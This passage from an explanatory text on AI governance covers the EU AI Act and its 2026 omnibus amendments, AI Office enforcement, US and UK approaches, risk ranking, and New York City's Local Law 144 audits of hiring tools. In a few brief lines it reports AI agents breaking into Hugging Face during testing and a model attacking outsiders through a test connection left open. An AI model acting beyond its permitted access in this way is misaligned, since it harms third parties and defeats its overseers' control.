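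| California's SB 813 | No | Assesses the risks of AI systems | Designation based on expertise, methods and independence |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Yes, large developers | Audits developers | Federal licence and oversight |

Illinois comes closest in what it compels companies to do. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers. The auditors check compliance but do not write the rules.

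California comes closer to a state-approved market for verification. Under SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations". But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly does not require companies to hire one, and the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. The verifiers may take payment from the companies they assess, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers much stronger protection from lawsuits, and so a better reason to pay for verification.

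Federal legislators are considering similar bodies. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two other bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, also rely on independent verifiers. Both would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models, using evidence from private verifiers.

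## What legislators and regulators must do themselves

Private auditors and verifiers can take over much of the work of checking AI companies, but governments still have to license them, decide what they must check and act when a company fails a check. Because governments can do this badly, legislators and regulators need rules too.

### Jobs for the state

An industry body's rules bind only its members, while a legal minimum also binds companies that never joined an association or signed a pledge. A provider that tests its hiring tool carefully is then less likely to lose customers to a careless rival.

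Legislators can also decide who owes what at each stage, instead of leaving this to contracts that favour the stronger party. The EU's AI Act requires most companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026 and introduced fines for breaching this duty. It also specified what a company must give another that adapts its system for a high-risk use, including documents and information about known ways the system fails. But a company avoids the duty to help adapters if it clearly specifies that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, and cautious lawyers may put that clause in every contract.

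A regulator can demand a provider's test results, whereas a jobseekers' group can only ask for them. Legislators sometimes also have to permit checks that another law makes difficult. An engineer who wants to know whether postcodes stand in for ethnicity needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law tightly restricts. The omnibus lets both providers and deployers use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, provided they delete it afterwards. The supermarket could therefore run its own check on the tool, although this provision does not require it to.

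Regulators can make companies' private promises enforceable. If a company under investigation offers commitments to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the act's rules on models, the office can make them binding and fine the company for breaking them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat false public statements about a product as deception. This gives some force to companies' voluntary safety frameworks, though it may also lead companies to promise less.

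The last job is to protect people who have no bargaining power. Rejected applicants are not parties to the contract between the provider and the supermarket, so they cannot ask for better terms. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a regulator. It also lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain a provider's documents through the national authority that supervises AI products, which most applicants could not do alone.

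### The EU AI Act on the grid

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts CVs, are subject to detailed duties. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties, and most other systems to almost no duties.

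The hiring tool is therefore a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply, its place on the grid will look roughly like this.

| Stage | Duties on companies | Measures at other scales |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Avoid the banned practices | Commission keeps the list of bans under review |
| Data | Provider states what the data are meant to measure and examines them for bias | |
| Training | Provider documents its design choices, and the developer of any underlying general model documents that model | |
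| Evaluation | Provider tests the tool's accuracy and robustness | Member states run test environments called sandboxes |
| Release | Provider declares that the tool complies and registers it | |
| Use and monitoring | Provider monitors the tool and reports serious incidents; supermarket appoints trained overseers and tells applicants about the tool | Applicants may complain and ask for an explanation |
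| Retirement | Provider keeps its documents until ten years after the tool went on sale | |

The act affects practitioners only through their employers. It originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. Since the omnibus, companies must only take measures to support that literacy, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. A short online course might now be enough, though it would not fill practitioners' gaps in technical knowledge.

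Developers of general-purpose models must document each model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance. Others, such as Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, have to demonstrate compliance some other way.

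Harmonised standards will have a stronger legal effect for high-risk systems. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a regulator must presume that a provider who follows them complies with the matching parts of the act. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission has yet to adopt the standards that companies need. Until it does, the hiring tool's provider knows that it must look for bias but not which tests to run or how large a gap between men and women is acceptable.

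Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that legislators cannot remove all of this uncertainty in advance and should not try. Some vagueness makes developers, auditors and regulators work out together what a requirement means for a real system, and what they learn can inform standards and eventually the law. This vagueness will appeal less to companies deciding whether to invest than to scholars of regulation, but a standard written too early could lock in a poor test, such as an impact ratio of 1.00.

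Regulatory sandboxes are meant to support that learning. In a sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time before release, under a plan agreed with the regulator. Officials can then see the data and training stages, which they would otherwise know only from documents. But companies volunteer for sandboxes, so the regulator will probably meet the more careful providers.

A provider of a high-risk system must follow a plan for monitoring it after release. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for these plans, but under the omnibus it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary one. This lets each provider fit the plan to its product but will make plans harder for inspectors to compare.

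### What applies in December 2026

The omnibus postponed the parts of the act that matter most for the hiring tool.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties, and disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
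| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; older generators must mark their output as artificial |
| 2 August 2027 | National sandboxes (postponed from August 2026) |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (postponed from August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (postponed from August 2027) |

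In December 2026 the provider of a hiring tool therefore has to obey the bans, the weakened literacy duty, and ordinary laws on discrimination and data protection. The AI Act does not yet require it to examine its data for bias. The European Union said it delayed this requirement because the standards and the national authorities were late. Companies had reasonably asked how they could comply with rules that nobody had yet turned into tests. But the delay means that applicants whom such tools reject must wait another sixteen months for this protection.

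A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Selling one copy before then is enough to qualify. A provider that lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027 can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting the new requirements. This spares companies from rebuilding products that were legal when they launched, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and leave a faulty design unchanged. Public authorities' older high-risk systems, however, must comply by August 2030.

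The revised dates also leave little time for learning. Sandboxes do not have to open until four months before the rules on hiring apply, and the guidance on monitoring plans is due three months before those rules apply.

### The cells the act leaves empty

The act does little to regulate which problems developers choose to work on. Apart from its bans, it doesn't require anyone to justify building a hiring tool or to ask whether past hiring is a sensible target. The closest it comes is the duty to state what the data are meant to measure. A provider that wrote "applicants whom recruiters hired" would at least put the biased label on record, and an inspector could then question it, though probably after the tool was finished.

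At release, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance. The act requires an outside assessor for some other systems, including certain biometric ones, but not for hiring tools. The audit in the earlier example would therefore be voluntary.

Affected communities have rights mainly after something has gone wrong. The act does not oblige a provider to consult jobseekers about a hiring tool. Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, but they are mostly public bodies, companies providing public services, and certain lenders and insurers. A supermarket using a hiring tool to recruit its own staff is exempt from this assessment. Professional communities have almost no role under the act, except where their members sit on standards committees or advise the Commission.

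Another gap is that the act mostly does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption spares laboratories paperwork, but the break-ins during tests are an argument against it. Developers of models already on sale have continuing duties, so the gap is widest for internal models that a company never intends to release.

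Almost no rules cover the retirement stage either. The provider must keep documents, and a regulator can order an unlawful system off the market, but no rule requires the provider to trace old scores that employers still hold.

### Who enforces the act

Who supervises the hiring tool depends on who built the model inside it. If the provider used another company's general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises that company, while a national authority supervises the provider and the supermarket. If the model's developer sells its own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool, but the supermarket still answers to the national authority. A national authority that suspects the developer of a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office has four months to either confirm that it will act or explain why it won't.

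The AI Office's powers over such tools resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. The office can begin with a simple request for information, which a company may decline but may not answer falsely. It can then compel a reply, inspect the company's premises in the EU, negotiate binding commitments, impose a fine or order the system off the market. A company that still refuses to cooperate can face a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that is up to €500,000 a day.

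The Commission can evaluate the models themselves, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so the fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler warns companies that the requests, headed "Simple request for information", were less simple than the heading suggests.

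### The American mix

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025), in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, collected 129 AI laws and proposals from Europe, the United States and Canada up to October 2023. Of these, 116 were American. Over half of the 129 came from states and another 22 per cent from local governments. The American count is high partly because the United States has many legislatures, while one EU law can cover 27 countries. The count also includes bills that never passed.

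California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the largest AI developers. The laws differ on whether a company must publish its safety plans, submit to an audit or both. A state can try a rule that Congress would not pass. But the protection people get depends on where they live, and companies have to track many sets of requirements.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. A provision in a budget bill would have kept states from doing so for years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Illinois and California passed further AI laws in 2026.

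The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used an old consumer protection law to investigate AI companies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month, Axios reported that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives and had sent similar demands to people at other companies (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models.

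The inquiry shows that a government can obtain information without a new AI law. But to bring a case, the FTC has to show unfair or deceptive practices, which is easier when a company has broken a promise than when it never mentioned a danger. The FTC's independence is also in question, since Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, saying their service did not fit the administration's priorities.

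### The British reliance on sector regulators

The United Kingdom has mostly left AI to its existing regulators, each dealing with it in its own field. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (Roberts, Babuta and colleagues, 2023) traces this policy to 2018, when the government agreed with a parliamentary committee that a general AI law would be inappropriate. In 2020 the regulators for competition, data protection and communications set up a forum to coordinate their work, and the financial regulator joined a year later. A 2023 policy paper added five principles, including fairness and accountability, but gave the regulators no new powers to enforce them.

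Roberts and colleagues see strengths in this approach. A medical regulator understands a diagnostic tool better than a general AI agency would, and guidance is quicker to change than a statute. The approach works less well for general-purpose systems, which extend beyond any single regulator's remit. Regulators also move at different speeds. The data protection authority was among the most active, while the equality regulator, an obvious choice to oversee a biased hiring tool, produced no guidance on AI between 2018 and 2021. The 2023 paper also admitted that the government did not yet know how to divide responsibility among the companies in a supply chain, which the AI Act sets out at length.

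The policy has changed little in outline. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

### Ranking risks

A regulator in any of these systems has to decide what to look at first. The EU uses risk-based regulation, in which regulators put most effort into the uses that seem most dangerous. Fry makes two criticisms of this approach, both drawing on Black's work.

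The usual definition of a risk is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its impact. This definition works when inspectors have long experience of a hazard, such as *Salmonella* in meat. Black distinguishes such calculable risks from uncertainties, where people know what might happen but not how likely it is, and from harms that nobody has thought of yet. Fry places some effects of new AI systems in this last group. On this view, calling them risks suggests that regulators have more control over the future than they do.

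Fry's other criticism is that someone has to choose which outcomes count as bad and how bad they are. People make that choice from their own position in society, so the harms they overlook tend to fall on groups with less power. One of Fry's examples is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that mostly returned pictures of Black women. Such a search engine might count as minimal risk under the AI Act, although the stereotype could affect someone's career. Even experts applying the same law may disagree. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK worked under the same EU food safety rules but scored the risks of food businesses very differently.

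The criticism about uncertainty is weaker against the AI Act than the act's label suggests, because the act's categories do not depend on calculated probabilities. Legislators listed the uses that worried them and, for general models, set a threshold of computing power. Fry's other criticism is stronger as a result, because the list is openly a political choice. The omnibus describes sexual images made without consent as violence "in particular" against women, yet the original act did not ban systems that produce them. Legislators corrected the list in 2026, after "nudification" apps had spread.

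The best defence of ranking is that regulators cannot inspect everything. Suppose a regulator has time to inspect only one of three systems. It counts an unfairly lost interview as one unit of harm and a serious injury as 1,000.

| System | Chance of a serious fault | Harm if the fault occurs | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool | 0.30 | 2,000 lost interviews = 2,000 | 600 |
| Warehouse robot | 0.01 | 50 serious injuries = 50,000 | 500 |
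| New general-purpose model | Between 0.0001 and 0.05 | 100,000 | Between 10 and 5,000 |

If the regulator leaves the general model aside, it should inspect the hiring tool. But if it counted an injury as 1,500 units, the robot's expected harm would rise to 750 and the robot would come first. Statistics cannot determine which weight is right. The regulator also cannot tell whether the general model belongs at the top or the bottom of the list. The invented figures therefore support both of Fry's criticisms, but the regulator can still carry out only one inspection.

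A regulator that refused to rank and took complaints in order of arrival would still favour people who know that an algorithm rejected them and have time to write. Officials also spread their attention unevenly whether or not anyone publishes a ranking. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compared 684 American federal documents on AI with the judgements of 272 experts. The experts rated finance and healthcare as highly vulnerable to AI risks, but these sectors received less attention in the documents than public administration and national security. Hung and colleagues do not conclude that finance and healthcare lack protection, because the documents include proposals and leave out general laws on banking and medicine.

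A regulator can make a ranking less arbitrary by publishing its weights, so that the people affected can dispute them. It can also inspect some systems at random from the supposedly safe group. If a tenth of those systems had serious faults, 20 thorough random inspections would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one. Fry, following Black and Robert Baldwin, similarly wants regulators to check whether their methods work and change those that do not.

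### Staff, skills and independence

The fewer capable people a regulator has, the more it must ration its attention. The EU unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff a few days before its enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October, people within Europe were criticising the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Headcount doesn't measure skill, and the AI Office can appoint outside experts and, for the systems it supervises, recover its costs from companies that break the rules. Even so, 36 people are few for a unit that has to understand models from several of the world's richest companies.

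The office also depends on others to tell it when something has gone wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reports this in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, and describes three new channels that may help. They take complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on general-purpose models, and reports from whistleblowers.

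National authorities are further behind. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. National authorities will supervise most hiring tools, so this delay matters more for those tools than the size of the AI Office does. Governments have thus helped to delay companies' duties by failing to set up regulators.

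EU law does try to govern regulators as well as companies. The AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff, and the omnibus adds a similar commitment for the AI Office. But that commitment applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office still gets only what the EU's budget allows, whereas a provider would not be excused for missing safety tests because its budget was tight.

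The AI Office also lacks legal independence. It belongs to a department of the European Commission, and Deckenbrunnen and colleagues call it a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in practice but none guaranteed by law. The Commission also promotes Europe's AI industry and conducts trade relations with the United States, which could make it reluctant to fine European or American developers. Keeping the Office inside the Commission does make it easier to coordinate AI policy with other laws. An independent agency would be better protected from political and commercial pressure, but harder for elected politicians to correct.

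Companies can hold the office to account more easily than the public can. They can see much of the evidence against them, and the EU's highest court can cancel or reduce a fine. The office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments, which helps everyone. It must answer a national authority within four months, but the act sets no such deadline for answering a rejected applicant who complains.

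Other governments are building the capacity to observe AI models without imposing duties on the developers, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The study covered the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI could act on what they found. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and four in five of the governing bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

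Expert staff also make mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the most skilled testers in any government, yet it left an internet connection open while a model attacked outsiders. It published a frank account, but a regulator that investigates itself may overlook faults in its own management. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation crashes and is separate from the agency that regulates airlines, so it can report when poor regulation contributed to an accident. A similar body for AI could examine the conduct of developers, testers and regulators together.

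## How rules at different scales support or undercut one another

The fifth premise in the case for multi-scalar governance is that measures at different scales can reinforce one another. The best-documented example comes from inside companies, where practitioners use the law to win time and money for their work. But measures can also leave gaps or undermine each other, as New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows.

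### Four relations between measures

One measure can back another with sanctions. Suppose an industry association tells its members to test their chatbots for dangerous medical advice. Members have more reason to obey if the health ministry fines companies that skip the test. In the regulatory pyramid, heavier sanctions support persuasion in the same way.

A measure at one scale can also produce information that is useful at another. If a chatbot company's engineers must log every failure, a regulator can use the log to decide which model to inspect first. The regulator can in turn warn the engineers about failures at other companies.

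A rule at one scale can displace a safeguard at another. A hospital's doctors might test a diagnostic tool on local patients every month. When a new law requires a yearly outside audit, the hospital may have the doctors stop the monthly tests to prepare for it. Patients are worse off if the audit is less thorough than the tests were.

Finally, the people responsible for each measure may assume that the other measure covers testing, so nobody does any. For example, a school may buy a plagiarism detector because it is certified, when the certifier checked only the maker's paperwork and expected schools to try the detector on their own pupils' essays.

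Two measures can be related in more than one of these ways. For example, the yearly audit could strengthen the hospital doctors' case for fixing a fault while taking up the time they need to find it.

### Regulation as a lever inside companies

An engineer who wants three weeks to test a hiring tool for bias is asking managers to delay a launch. If the engineer can point to a law, the test becomes a requirement for selling the product. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies, found that practitioners often make this argument to win their managers' support.

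A law could influence companies before it was in force. Practitioners cited the AI Act while it was still pending, as well as European data protection law, which already applied. The prospect of regulation also led companies to write internal policies and create specialist jobs. Citing the law worked particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments, where managers already took legal risks seriously.

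Deng and colleagues cite six studies, including Orr and Davis's 21 interviews, for the claim that compliance is a powerful argument for practitioners to use with their employers. The evidence is mainly interviews in which practitioners described what had persuaded their employers. Practitioners are well placed to know which argument won them a budget, but they cannot know whether the company would have paid anyway. A larger budget also does not prove that the product became safer.

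Surveys offer some indirect evidence that laws direct practitioners' attention to the problems they cover, perhaps at the expense of others. Privacy came first in all four studies that compared practitioners' priorities, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied. European practitioners often traced their knowledge of privacy to data protection law.

A formal requirement can also have little effect. Deng and colleagues elsewhere cite Hyanghee Park and colleagues' 2022 study of AI in human resources, one of the six, for the finding that companies in regulated fields made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. If courts accept such a requirement as proof of good conduct, the result is the legal endogeneity that Edelman described. The law helps an engineer most when the company must show what the test found and how it responded.

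### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualities the tool will assess.

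City officials began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its supporters expected job applicants to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would push employers to use fairer ones.

The law does not require an employer to act on the audit results. The supermarket could publish an impact ratio of 0.60 and keep using its hiring tool, although it might be breaking other discrimination laws. The provider that built the tool need not have it audited. Auditors need not examine age or disability, so applicants over fifty would learn nothing about their chances. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer may refuse.

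The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the theoretical maximum is about $547,500 a year.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. Each employer decides for itself whether its tools meet this test, and nobody has to approve the decision.

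The supermarket rejects the 280 or so applicants outside the top twenty solely because of the ranking, so the law probably applies. But suppose the supermarket combines the tool's score with work experience and availability. If the weights are 34, 33 and 33 per cent, the law applies because the tool's score counts most. If the supermarket changes them to 33, 34 and 33, and never lets the score overrule the other factors, it needs no audit, even though almost the same people would get interviews.

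The original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. The final definition was narrower, and later research found that industry lobbying had shaped it.

### Few audits and fewer notices

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for evidence that employers were complying. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Wright and colleagues checked the results and found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit report and 12 a notice.

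These figures do not show that 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about supermarkets.

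The published results looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below the four-fifths threshold (0.8). But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fell below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

Federal discrimination law gives employers a reason to hide a bad result, because rejected applicants or a federal agency could use it as evidence. Suppose an employer compares the maximum city fine with $365,000, the sum in a 2023 age discrimination case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists among 39 employment cases. Let *f* be the chance of the full fine for hiding an audit, and *s* the amount by which publishing it raises the chance of such a payment. Hiding the audit is cheaper when

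365,000*s* > 547,500*f*, or *s* > 1.5*f*.

Federal law was supposed to deter discrimination, but here it discourages employers from publishing evidence of it. Weak enforcement by the city makes this conflict worse. If the city almost never fines anyone, *f* is close to zero, and even a slight risk of a lawsuit makes hiding the audit worthwhile.

### What the published audits reveal

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios.

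Many of the ratios are unreliable, since 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool passes 45 of 100 women and half of the men, for an impact ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's pass rate would be 45/150 and the ratio only 0.60. If it passed them, the ratio would be about 1.27. Under this kind of extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others.

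Auditors may also combine data from different employers and jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for blurring the distinction between positions. This can hide a serious gap in one position, as these invented figures show.

| Job | Women who pass | Men who pass | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.20 |
| Manager | 10 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 0.40 |
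| Both together | 70 of 150 | 75 of 150 | 0.93 |

(The table divides by the men's rate throughout to make the rows comparable. The city's formula would give the women applying as cashiers 1.00.)

The rules allow invented test data if an employer has too little real data. Some auditors used randomly generated scores, which don't show how a tool treats real applicants. An employer can therefore obey the law and still publish an audit with almost no information about its own hiring.

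### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the city's AI hiring law. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the companies and found 17 possible cases that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. The Comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and operators directed only three correctly.

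Two complaints are poor evidence that applicants were satisfied. The department relied on applicants to report breaches, while applicants relied on employers to tell them about the tools, which employers had a reason not to do. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing. Applicants are least able to report those employers.

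Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm sells bias audits, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's work is an example of governance at another scale, because a state official checked a city regulator and exposed failures that the regulator had not found.

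### The missing scales and the price of adding them

Local Law 144 acts mainly on employers that are already using a tool. A fuller design would add duties and powers elsewhere.

| What was missing | What the city could have added | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Control over developers' early choices | Employers may use only tools whose makers document the target, the data and known faults | Extra work for makers, hardest for small ones |
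| Auditors' access to data | A right to examine the tool and the employer's own results, with penalties for altering them | Protecting applicants' personal data and makers' trade secrets |
| Applicants' power to complain | A direct notice to every applicant, human review on request and a right to sue | Recruiters' time and the cost of defending weak claims |
| Active inspection | A public register of tools and audits, with random checks | Permanent staff who understand statistics |

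The city put the duty on employers partly because it has little power over software companies based elsewhere. It would avoid some of this difficulty if it allowed employers to use only tools that come with documentation. A supermarket chain could probably get the documents from its provider, but a small shop might have to give up the tool. The documents would at least reveal the biased label.

Auditors need more than a spreadsheet of results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Usually neither the employer nor its auditor can see the tool maker's training data. *Access Denied* (2025) recommends giving auditors detailed data and documentation, and imposing legal duties to keep the data intact, because a company could otherwise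 "fake fairness" by changing its data before handing it over.

Applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144 over a missing audit, but they can sue for discrimination under other laws. One such case, Mobley v. Workday, is against a maker of hiring software and was ongoing when *Beyond Explanation* listed it. A lawsuit can reach companies that the city's law does not cover, but it takes years and starts with someone who suspects that software rejected them.

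Inspection need not be very expensive. If 2,000 employers registered their tools and the city checked a tenth of them each year, at 40 hours per check, inspectors would need 8,000 hours, or about five full-time jobs. Wright et al. and Gerchick et al. also recommend a central public collection of audits, which would cost even less. Several employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the public could no longer compare them.

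A stricter law could lead more employers to abandon automated tools. Some had done so before any enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Abandoning the tools would reduce discrimination only if the recruiters who took over were fairer than the software, and the law does not require anyone to audit recruiters.

### Was the law too narrow or just too weak?

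A sceptic can blame New York's disappointing results on a badly written law and weak enforcement, rather than on how rules at different scales interact. Legislators wrote a definition that employers could escape, set low fines and gave the department no power to demand documents before a complaint. The department then did little with the powers it had. In the sceptic's view, one well-written law on employers, with competent inspectors, would have been enough.

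The Comptroller's audit is strong evidence for the sceptic, because it found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, without a new duty on developers or a right for applicants to sue. Better drafting would also fix many of the faults in the audits that the law requires. The city could extend the law to cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, as Wright and colleagues suggest, and require separate results for each job.

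But stricter enforcement of the existing law would mostly produce more audits like the ones Gerchick and colleagues studied, many of which were uninformative even when they followed the rules. Even after a perfect audit, the supermarket could not correct the biased label, because only the provider can retrain the model. A large customer could threaten to change provider, but a small employer has no such influence, so a duty on the provider could get the model corrected where redrafting the employer's duties could not.

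The two explanations overlap, since leaving developers out was itself a drafting choice. They differ more clearly on what to do first. The evidence favours fixing the definition and the inspections before adding duties at other scales. Developers' records are of little use if nobody has hired an auditor to check them, and people can't make much use of a right to complain if the helpline sends them to the wrong office.

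New York's experience cannot show that the fuller design would have worked, because no comparable city has tried it. Adding measures would also add handovers that could fail. The city could learn a good deal by applying the law to all ranking tools and inspecting employers properly for two years. If employers complied and the gaps between groups remained, that would be much better evidence that the law also needs to cover the companies that build the tools.

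## Many governing bodies or one central authority

The sceptic about New York's hiring law wanted a better rule and more inspectors, but other critics think the work of governing AI should not be divided at all. When many bodies share it, each may leave a problem to the others, and a company may have to document the same product several times. A developer can also take its project to whichever body requires the least, which scholars of international institutions call forum shopping.

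Duplicated requirements favour large companies. If ten authorities each required their own $50,000 audit of a hiring tool, a company would pay $500,000. That is 10 per cent of yearly revenue for a start-up that earns $5 million, but only 0.005 per cent for a company that earns $10 billion. The larger company may even welcome rules that keep the start-up out of the market.

The most serious objection to having many governing bodies is that they might fail to prevent a disaster. If several bodies share the oversight of a hiring tool badly, some people lose interviews, but many people could die if none of a dozen regulators can stop a company from training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Critics conclude that one body must have the power to stop projects with risks of this size.

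### Calls for a single regulator

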